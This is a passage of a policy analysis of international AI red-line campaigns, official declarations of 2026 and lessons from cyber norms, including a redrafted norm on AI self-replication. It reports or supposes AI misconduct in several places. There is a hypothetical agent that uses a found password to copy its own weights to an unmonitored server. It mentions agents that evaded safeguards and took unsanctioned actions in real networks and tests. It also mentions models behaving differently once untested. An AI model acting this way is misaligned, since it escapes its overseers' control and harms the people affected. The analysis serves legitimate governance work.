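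Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which describes itself as "civil society-led". It lists 11 former heads of state and ministers among its supporters but no serving government as a sponsor. This makes it more independent than the GCSC, which had Dutch and French funding, but it also means that no foreign ministry was committed to bringing its text into negotiations.

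There is not much text to carry, because the letter doesn't say what the red lines are. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives ten examples and adds that the campaign does not endorse any specific ones. It leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Six examples restrict uses:

- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
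- social scoring and mass surveillance
- letting AI pass for a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
- manipulating whole populations with superhuman powers of persuasion

The other four examples are about what systems can do. They cover self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and systems that humans could not immediately shut down if they lost control. The examples on weapons and self-replication closely follow the Beijing statement, and the website credits the one on self-replication to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. The shutdown rule comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society text. Experts have borrowed from each other, much as the GCSC drew on the Dutch report and the Internet Rights Charter.

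The campaign somewhat overstates how much governments have already accepted. It notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but the recommendation is not binding. China is one of the 193, so adoption is weak evidence of how a government uses AI.

The organisers then tried to make the examples more definite. They held six workshops in five countries in six months and spoke with diplomats from over twenty countries. The campaign says the same six subjects "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" seems too strong, because the same campaign convened the workshops after publishing examples on all six subjects. The GCSC's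 survey of engineers had a similar weakness, since the respondents had chosen to take part.

One of these meetings was the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, held in London with 76 experts from 16 countries. Its report, published in February 2026, sorts the possible red lines into seven domains instead of six. The broad subjects are fairly stable across expert texts, but the list is not yet settled.

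In September 2026 the organisers issued a more specific proposal, the *Statement on RSI 2026*, with AI Safety Connect, which runs events for diplomats and researchers. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. They asked governments to limit it "until it can be done safely". AI companies already have internal limits of this kind, but they set, measure and judge these limits themselves. The organisers wanted governments to use them as the basis for a common threshold that outsiders could verify. Experts had already asked for a limit on self-improvement thirty months earlier, in the first of the Beijing lines.

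### Other drafts of 2026

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, also published a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers, hosted the launch on 6 July 2026, the same month the UN was due to hold AI talks in the city. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes a discussion of whether the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control could serve as models for an agreement before a major crisis forces one. The GCSP disclaims responsibility for the report's content, so the launch gave the Compact visibility among diplomats but not the GCSP's endorsement.

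The Global Council for Responsible AI is also drafting red lines, through its International AI Safety Commission. One of the council's commissioners, a former Intel manager, argued for this work in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026). She described a project in which technology companies, nonprofits and police cut the time needed to pass on leads about abused children from about 30 days to about 24 hours. She concluded that competitors can cooperate when the aim is more important than their business. However, nobody in that project had to give up a product or a military advantage.

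With so many drafts, a government that likes the idea of red lines can praise them all without choosing one. Official technical bodies may be better placed to write the details. The campaign points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons and in March 2026 began to list ways people could misuse AI to make them. The organisation already has a treaty to interpret, so it could add guidance on AI without asking states for a new prohibition. The Netherlands used the same approach when it attached the public core to norm 13(f).

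### A military commission on the GCSC's model

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) is the body that most resembles the GCSC. The Dutch government announced it in February 2023, at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted in The Hague. South Korea held the second summit. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which had helped to run the GCSC, provides the commission's secretariat. The chair is Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, and the GCSC's first chair was a former Estonian foreign minister.

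The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The report is mostly guidance on how to build responsibility into military systems, from design to use. It is not a short list of prohibitions, so it has no single sentence that can be traced the way the GCSC's 18 words can be traced in the Paris Call.

About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. This was the first summit after the commission's report, so the report did not set off a cascade of endorsements. It is unclear how much the report shaped the Spanish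 document, or whether it contributed to the lower number of endorsements. American policy had also changed since the Seoul summit.

In December 2024, nine months before the commission reported, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored. The Netherlands had likewise proposed a norm on the public core before the GCSC had a text. A sponsor can therefore explain why military AI reached the UN, but the commission's recommendations came too late to do so.

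### Nuclear weapons and the EU's bans

Governments have made two kinds of commitment that look like AI red lines, and both owe little to the recent campaigns.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On the scale of four grades of adoption, this counts as endorsing a norm. Their statement isn't a treaty, and outsiders cannot check whether either country follows it.

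The presidents' agreement has no documented link to an expert text, and the dates make one doubtful. The United States, Britain and France had stated a similar policy in 2022, two years before the Beijing statement. The Beijing lines also concern help with designing weapons of mass destruction, whereas the two presidents spoke about the decision to use them. The experts seem instead to have borrowed from the governments, since the Global Call later cited the presidents' agreement as a precedent. The campaign also broadened the agreement. Its example would keep AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launches, and its website describes this as a principle the two countries had already agreed to. A system that helps to decide whether an incoming missile is real would arguably break the campaign's version but not the presidents'.

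The EU went further and enacted prohibitions. Its AI Act of 2024 bans practices including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. In 2026 the EU added bans on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. The ban on child sexual abuse material matches part of the Global Call's example on children.

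Part of the link between experts and the original list is documented. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts, who recommended in 2019 that the EU ban the mass scoring of individuals. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a ban on social scoring. As an official panel advising the body that appointed it, the group had an easier route than an outside campaign. Even so, one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had dropped the term "red lines" from its ethics guidelines under pressure from industry. Some of the substance survived without the term, as happened with the public core at the UN.

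The additions of 2026 followed a scandal in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had made it produce sexualised images of real people. That scandal is a more obvious cause than any expert text. The Global Call had asked for a ban on AI-generated abuse material, but child protection groups had also asked for one.

None of these bans resembles the Beijing lines on self-replication or deception. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not list capabilities that a model must never have.

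### The declarations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 governments began to use language closer to that of the experts. On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most advanced ones). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders had endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. Three days later the campaign's organisers said more than 27 had. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch.

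The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance, and bring governments together when an AI system crosses "defined capability thresholds". Many experts use "red line" to mean a capability threshold, so the leaders endorsed the concept. But they did not define any thresholds, and crossing one would lead to a meeting instead of a prohibition. They also do not ask for a pause or slowdown in the text, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek account of Stubb and Støre's interview with Politico. Stubb said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Global Call had also suggested as a model.

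The leaders said they were responding to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real networks. The Greek account mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The leaders' call came a year after the campaign began and shared some of its aims, but the organisers said only that they welcomed it. The experts may have supplied ideas that governments used once the incidents had alarmed them. Showing that the campaign had more influence than that would require drafts or testimony of the kind that exists for the first Paris Call.

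The leaders' call also had critics who wanted stronger measures. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German digital rights group, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and make developers liable. This is a serious objection to new red lines, because most of the incidents that alarmed the leaders involved break-ins, which are already illegal in many countries. But existing law is less useful against a capability that has not yet harmed anyone.

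The American government preferred promises from companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the commitments as internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the results. It found that these hardly went beyond what leading companies were already doing. The accord has no red lines and no documented link to an expert proposal for them. It says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but such a law would only make these procedures compulsory.

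A week earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. He was more willing to talk to China directly. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for his meeting with Xi that month, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for communicating about incidents. Talking could help in a crisis, but neither government is known to have accepted a limit or drawn on an expert text, although the Beijing scientists had shown that people from both countries could agree on a list of red lines.

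The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign had hoped it would consult scientists, civil society and industry, and summarise a set of red lines in its outcome document. But the General Assembly had set it up for discussion, with no power to adopt binding rules, and had excluded military uses from its remit. In late September the campaign's organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations on thresholds, which suggests the July meeting had not produced what they wanted.

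### A second Paris Call

France then repeated its 2018 method of having governments and companies sign the same document. On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting where participants agreed on the text of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Microsoft again signed, and the United States and China again did not, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

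The new Call started with far fewer states than the first, which had 51 at its launch. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six. The companies that signed matter more this time because they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which build the systems in question. Google and Meta did not sign.

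Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to reporting serious incidents, and to providing channels for whistleblowers. In the commitment closest to a red line, developers promise to build ways to shut down any model operations "within their control", including during training and in-house use. The Global Call's example on termination would forbid anyone to develop a system that people could not shut down. The Paris text requires developers to build an off switch but does not forbid them to develop the system. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded or that a system has made of itself.

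In 2018 France turned the GCSC's prohibition into a plan to work together to "prevent" attacks, and the EU turned it into a task for an agency. The 2026 declaration likewise sets out things to do, but nobody has shown that its drafters started from an expert's prohibition and softened it. It names several predecessors, including the leaders' call of September and the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but not the Global Call or the Beijing statement. LawZero, the safety organisation that Bengio founded, supported the declaration, so at least one of the experts who wrote the proposals was close to it. CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call from Paris, complained that the declaration was too weak. As Stanciuc noted, it contains no shared limits on risk.

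| Official text | What it contains | Grade on red lines | Documented link to an expert text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Endorsed | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024, with additions of 2026 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | Enacted | Partial: an official expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | A forum for discussion | No adoption documented | None, though campaigners asked it to take up red lines |
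| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Capability thresholds, left undefined | The concept endorsed, but no particular line | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' internal controls and outside assessment | None | None |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks and an incident channel | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Evaluation, reporting and shutdown mechanisms | Safeguards endorsed, but no limits | None to a red-line proposal |

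Companies have also set their own limits. In Seoul, leading developers pledged to define the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable. The campaign also cites a dispute of early 2026 over Anthropic's contract with the American defence department, worth $200 million. The company would not drop terms that restricted the use of its AI for mass surveillance at home and in fully autonomous weapons. This refusal is closer to observing a red line than anything in the table, because the company risked losing money over it. But the restrictions were one company's policy, and a competitor was free to accept the terms Anthropic refused.

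### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

National law could in principle supply what the declarations lack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and draft rules in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. It looks for provisions on serious-risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and records the absence of any rule on a subject as a finding.

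Sixteen of the twenty dealt with at least three of the four subjects, and eleven dealt with all four. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Many countries have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings.

Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Enforcement therefore begins only after harm occurs. A country that bans the use of AI to attack a power grid can prosecute the attacker afterwards, but the ban does not cover a company that releases a system able to carry out the attack. The Beijing scientists wanted to prevent such releases. Only about a fifth of the prohibitions address what a system can do, as the scientists'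 red lines would require.

This pattern has practical causes. Four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. They already supervised banks, online platforms or other businesses that use technology, so they naturally regulate what those businesses do. A model's capabilities depend on how its developer trains it, usually in the United States or China, and most of the twenty governments cannot license or tax that developer. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst whose argument the study discusses, concludes that such countries should focus on how people deploy AI and stop trying to constrain its development from outside.

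Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that countries can close many gaps at home before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. Their working paper has links to the campaign, since one author works at The Future Society and the acknowledgements thank both lead organisers of the Global Call. These ties give no obvious reason to doubt the counts, which would disappoint anyone hoping for quick progress on red lines. The sample leaves out the United States and China, and the data stop at 30 July 2026, before the autumn declarations. Those declarations would not have changed the share of binding law, since none is binding.

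### The end of 2026

The Global Call set a very hard target, and its organisers seem to have known it. In their letter, they demand an operational agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. On their website, they plan only for a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers launching treaty talks, by that date. Either outcome would have fallen short of the letter's demand.

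The plan fell behind schedule early. The organisers had wanted states to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, but their account of the summit mentions only a workshop. When the campaign launched, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* described the United States and China as unlikely to slow down to enact red lines, and by late November 2026 neither had done so.

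The clearest test came that month in Geneva, where states discussed autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's examples. They had been discussing these weapons for well over a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed doing so. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the conference worked by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported. The extension leaves open whether any rules would be binding.

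Meanwhile, armies are using weapons that come close to the proposed line. Mother Jones describes drones in the war in Ukraine whose software takes over for the last 500 metres before the target. A government could say that a human kept meaningful control by choosing the target, while a critic could answer that nobody can call the drone back. States would have to agree on what counts as meaningful control before a ban could work, and each year of fighting gives more of them a reason to prefer a looser definition.

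On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new request from Guterres for a global framework on managing AI risks within a year. That would move the deadline to late 2027. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it.

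## What made norms adoptable, applied to the wording of AI red lines

Anyone who persuades governments to negotiate AI red lines will soon have to decide how precise the wording should be. According to the 2019 final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), governments may not agree on a norm that is too precise, and it may leave out some harmful conduct. If the norm is too vague, nobody can tell how to follow it.

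The GCSC wrote each norm in a few lines and explained it in a separate background text. The norm on the public core has 34 words, and its explanation fills two pages. Diplomats could discuss the one sentence while engineers checked the explanation to see whether the norm covered time servers. The UN did much the same more slowly, publishing the short norm 13(f) in 2015 and guidance on it in 2021.

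French, EU and UN drafters took words from the GCSC's one-sentence norm, but none of them adopted the accompanying explanation. Russia did use the definition, but to argue for a treaty. This matters because the exceptions for spies are mostly in the explanation and are only implied in the norm by words like "general". Anyone drafting an AI red line should therefore put whatever must survive adoption in the rule itself, and keep the annex for details that can change.

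### The cyber cases compared

The table includes the GCSC's norms on tampering and botnets because they had the same authors and funders as its norm on the public core but did much worse.

| Proposal | Scope | Threshold | Exceptions | State sponsor | Link to an agreed text | Grade of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public core | Routing, naming and other shared infrastructure | Intentional, substantial and general damage | Espionage and limited operations | The Netherlands and France | Norm 13(f), from 2020 | Endorsed in substance; protection enacted in the EU |
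| Elections | Equipment and software essential to voting | Intent to disrupt, with no minimum damage | Disinformation and leaks fall outside | France, for a protective version | Norm 13(f), where elections count as critical | Endorsed |
| Tampering | Products before release | Substantial harm to stability | Small numbers of targeted devices | None for the ban | The UN's supply chain norm | Supply chain security endorsed, but not the ban |
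| Botnets | The general public's devices | None | Devices of chosen adversaries | None | None | None |
| Financial data | Integrity of banks' data and algorithms | Deliberate manipulation | Spying and outages fall outside | None | A G20 communiqué of 2017 | Protection of financial services endorsed, but not the norm |
| Digital Geneva Convention | Attacks on civilians, companies and infrastructure, plus software flaws | None | Wartime falls outside | None | The 1949 convention, by analogy | None |

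### Five candidate lessons

The evidence that a proposal should have a narrow object is mixed. The best evidence for it is Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention, which covered everything from power grids to undisclosed software flaws and which no government took up. But Carnegie's much narrower norm on financial data also failed, and the GCSC's public core isn't very narrow, since its list extends to data centres and password managers.

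The public core norm also suggests that a threshold should allow what governments already do. The Dutch proposal of 2015 had no threshold, whereas 51 states signed a text that included the GCSC's threshold within a year of the GCSC publishing it. The election norm fits this pattern less well, because it has no minimum level of damage and did about as well at the UN. The botnet norm made a generous exception for governments, but they ignored the norm anyway.

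A drafter might also write each red line so that a government can accept it without accepting the others. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace wanted governments to be able to embrace some of its norms while rejecting others, so that a dispute over one would not delay the rest. It also saw room for small groups of like-minded states to agree on a norm and enforce it among themselves. In 2018, France took up five of the eight subjects. The UN's 11 norms of 2015 are a counterexample, since the General Assembly welcomed them as a package. A government may accept a norm it dislikes if the package includes one it wants. Governments that can choose freely tend to leave out whatever would restrain them most, and this roughly describes France's omission of tampering, botnets and the disclosure of software flaws.

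Attaching a proposal to an accepted norm worked for the Dutch at the UN, where they presented the public core as guidance on norm 13(f). Carnegie likewise presented its norm as the next step after a G20 communiqué, but without success. EU lawmakers, however, put the public core into the Cybersecurity Act without attaching it to any UN norm. Attachment also has a drawback, since the Dutch proposal took on 13(f)'s exemption for acts that international law allows.

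The best-supported lesson is to find a government willing to sponsor the text. The Netherlands and France did so for the public core norm, while Microsoft found no government to sponsor its text. But the Netherlands had asked a UN group for a norm on the public core in 2016–17 without success, and support for the military AI declarations fell in 2026 despite Dutch and South Korean sponsorship.

Some government officials like the idea of AI red lines, but the red lines have no such sponsor so far. Senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about them after the scientists' meeting in Beijing in 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects other Chinese statements, including an offer to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. MIRI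 is an American nonprofit whose researchers want an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it has a reason to look for such signals. Offering to discuss rules is a much smaller commitment than submitting a sentence to a UN group and defending it for a year, as the Dutch did.

All five lessons rest on little evidence. The table has only six rows, four of them from one commission, while five features that a proposal either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways. The public core norm was included because it did well, and by 2021 it had every recommended feature, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. The table also leaves out forgotten proposals, some of which were probably narrow, cautious and well sponsored. A drafter can use the lessons as a list of questions, but they don't predict what governments will accept.

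### A red line on AI replication, redrafted

The first of the Beijing red lines is a good one to practice on because it is short and later campaigns copied it. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. To replicate, a system would have to copy that file to another computer with suitable chips and run it there.

Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing dialogue, a system must not be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. This red line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

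As a rule for governments, the sentence has several gaps. It applies to AI systems, which can't sign agreements, and doesn't say who must ensure they comply. The words "able to" prohibit an ability, so a model could cross the line without copying itself. The sentence joins copying to self-improvement, which is a different problem. It requires human "assistance" as well as approval, although companies routinely use software to start extra copies without anyone's help. It also sets no threshold.

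Later versions differ on these points. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* drops "assistance" and adds "significantly" before "improving". World Economic Forum (2025) lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", which is an action rather than a capability.

Put into the GCSC's form, and limited to copying, the line might read:

> State and non-state actors should neither conduct nor knowingly allow unauthorised copying of advanced AI systems that intentionally and substantially damages people's ability to find and shut down every copy.

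| Element | Beijing line | First redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | AI systems | State and non-state actors |
| Act | Being able to copy or improve itself | Conducting or allowing unauthorised copying |
| Mental element | None | "Intentionally", and "knowingly" for those who allow it |
| Threshold | None | Substantial damage |
| Protected interest | Not stated | People's ability to find and shut down every copy |
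| Annex | None | Definitions and examples |

The protected interest comes from another statement by Chinese and Western scientists. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports their recommendation that crossing a red line should lead to the immediate termination of the system, "including all copies". This is possible only if somebody knows where the copies are. Like "general availability or integrity" in the cyber norm, the protected interest describes what has to keep working and leaves the list of equipment to the annex.

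The annex would have to define at least four terms, including "advanced", "copy" and "authorised". An "advanced" system could be one that has passed a standard test of its ability to copy itself, so that the norm doesn't cover spam filters. A "copy" would include a slightly altered version, since otherwise a system could escape the rule by changing a few weights. Copying would be "authorised" if a named person or organisation, not another AI system, had approved the number and location of copies in advance and kept a record.

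"Substantial" is harder to define. Under the cyber norm, damage has to reach the general population to count as substantial. A single stray copy on a rented server harms almost nobody, but it may be able to make more copies. The annex should therefore count even one copy as substantial if it can run and copy itself again where its operator can't stop it.

### Testing the wording

Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of its model in several data centres, and an AI agent running on that model manages the centres and starts more copies when demand rises. Read strictly, the Beijing line might not allow this, because no human assists with each copy. The redraft clearly allows it, because the company has authorised the copies, knows where they are and can turn them off.

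In the next case, a testing institute puts a model on a sealed network and asks it to copy itself to a second machine. If the model succeeds, it has crossed the Beijing line, because it has shown an ability that no system should have. That result makes sense if the aim is to stop such models from existing. The redraft allows the test because the testers approved the copy and can delete it.

The institute's position would change if the network turned out not to be sealed. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described tests in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute alone counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Testers who honestly believed their containment would hold have not "knowingly" allowed an escape, but after reports like these, testers who never checked it have a weaker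 excuse.

The last case worries the scientists most. A company assigns an agent to maintain some software. The agent comes across a password and, without being asked, copies its own weights to an unmonitored server and starts running there.

The word "intentionally" would exempt the company here, because it can truthfully say it didn't intend the copy. Attributing the intent to the agent would require diplomats to agree on whether software has intentions, and the company still wouldn't be in violation because the agent isn't a party to the norm. The GCSC used the word to spare engineers who mistype routing instructions, but with AI, accidents are the very danger at issue.

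In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) compare their draft treaty with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people. They point out that such wording would not stop anyone from making the prohibited thing by accident. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as if it were aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

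"Knowingly allow" covers more cases. The company knowingly allowed the copying if it had seen the agent try this in testing and released it without further safeguards, or if it discovered the copy and left it running. A government that learned of the copy and did nothing would also be in breach.

The weakness of "knowingly" is that it rewards companies for not looking. A developer that never tests for self-copying never knows. The GCSC's norm had the same gap, but it matters more here, because testing is the main way to find out what a model can do. IDAIS put the burden on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. A milder form of that duty fits into a second draft:

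> State and non-state actors should neither conduct nor knowingly allow unauthorised copying of advanced AI systems that substantially reduces people's ability to find and shut down every copy. Developers should take reasonable steps to learn whether their systems could copy themselves in this way and to prevent such copying.

| Case | Beijing line | First redraft | Second redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
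| A company runs many authorised copies | Doubtful if an agent starts them | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testers have a model copy itself on a sealed network | The model crosses the line if it succeeds | Allowed | Allowed |
| An agent copies itself unasked | The system crosses the line, but nobody is responsible | Not covered, since nobody intended it | A breach if the developer knew of the danger or took no reasonable steps |

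If the red line omits the word "intentionally", an honest mistake could count as a breach, such as an engineer leaving model weights on an open server. The annex could treat a company as compliant if it reports the mistake promptly and deletes the exposed copy, which would also encourage reporting.

Drafters also have to decide how to treat open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both released models this way. Nobody can find and shut down every copy of such a model, but the developer authorised the copying. A ban on open release would meet strong resistance in the United States and China, so a drafter who has learned from the public core norm would exempt open release. Even with this large exemption, whoever runs a downloaded model would have a duty not to let it spread by itself.

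The redraft also gives up much of what the scientists wanted. They would ban building any system able to replicate, whereas the redraft would allow such systems as long as people keep control of them. The GCSC made a similar compromise in 2017 when it let governments operate in the public core. The compromise is riskier for AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a record of the Athens Roundtable's red-line discussions, warns that once a system can deceive people and secure its own survival, the chance to intervene could quickly disappear.

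Governments might also adopt only the second sentence, which asks developers to take precautions. France and the EU both found precautions easier to accept than restraint. But a duty to test for self-copying would be useful even without the prohibition, so losing the prohibition would matter less here than it did for the public core.

A sponsor at the UN could try to attach the text to existing cyber norms. Under norm 13(i), states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious digital tools. Under 13(h), they should respond when another state asks them to curb malicious activity from their territory that targets critical infrastructure. Guidance on both norms could list an AI agent that copies itself from machine to machine as an example. That would avoid a fight over adding a twelfth norm, but a stray copy that hasn't yet attacked anything would be hard to describe as malicious.

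### Where the analogy with cyberspace is weak

A government gains little from breaking the internet, which it also uses, but crossing an AI red line may bring a commercial or military advantage, most obviously if the line prohibits self-improvement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at about seven months, so even a short pause could seem like a large sacrifice. Participants in Athens expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

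Unwanted replication is different in this respect, because a company whose model escapes loses control of a valuable product. Red lines of this kind are the natural place to start. But an army might want a cyberweapon that spreads by itself, and it would ask for an exception.

Private companies would also be the main actors, whereas the cyber norms are mostly about what states do to each other. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because only a few companies build the most capable models and each is subject to some government's laws. Several have published their own limits, and The Future Society records a proposal that regulators begin by checking whether companies keep to them. Checking existing limits is easier than inventing new ones, though a company can rewrite its own policy at any time. Companies can also threaten to withdraw their services from countries with strict rules.

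Numbers go out of date much faster in AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the limit. If the trend continued, somebody could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. Judgements about danger also go out of date. At a later IDAIS meeting, in London, scientists warned that people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

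Keeping numbers out of a rule helps stop it from going out of date. The phrase "people's ability to find and shut down every copy" will mean much the same in five years, and a technical body can revise the tests in the annex. This works for replication but not for limits on training, where the number is more or less the whole rule.

Definitions are unsettled too. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and may need refining to exclude spellcheckers, but a narrower one might encourage researchers to develop methods that fall outside it. Self-improvement is even harder to define because it comes in degrees. AI systems already help to train other AI systems, and participants in Athens thought any limit on this would look arbitrary. TC260, China's main standards body for AI, has also written that AI shows a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement",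 according to MIRI.

The term "public core" has never had an agreed definition, so UN members dropped it and described what the equipment does. Engineers at least agreed on what a router was, but there is no similar agreement on when an AI model has "improved itself".

The most serious difference is that a breach of an AI red line may go unnoticed. If routing fails across a continent, people notice within minutes, even if they don't know who caused it. A hidden copy of a model may show no signs, and a model may behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. They think it more promising to keep the weights inside a data centre and watch it closely.

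Some attacks on the internet's core, such as quietly forged certificates, are also invisible. Cyber norms exist anyway, but invisible attacks are one reason nobody can show that the norms work. Interviews and whistleblower protection would help uncover a large AI project, because hiding one requires many people to keep quiet. They would not help much in finding a copy of an AI system that the developer itself doesn't know about.

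### Binding rules or voluntary norms first

Some researchers see these differences as reasons to skip voluntary norms and start with a treaty. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted one. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards it. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would watch any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost about half a million dollars in 2025). The treaty would also restrict some research, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on computation less effective. The United States and China would lead the council in charge.

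They mainly argue that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be a catastrophe for everyone. A norm that most states follow most of the time is useful only when a breach does limited harm. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On this view, nobody can safely hold back without proof that the others are doing so, which a voluntary norm doesn't provide. The organisers of the Global Call reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of risks. They want any treaty to include a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body.

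People who don't share the researchers' fears can still see the force of this argument, but its strength depends a great deal on how likely and how sudden the catastrophe is, which experts dispute.

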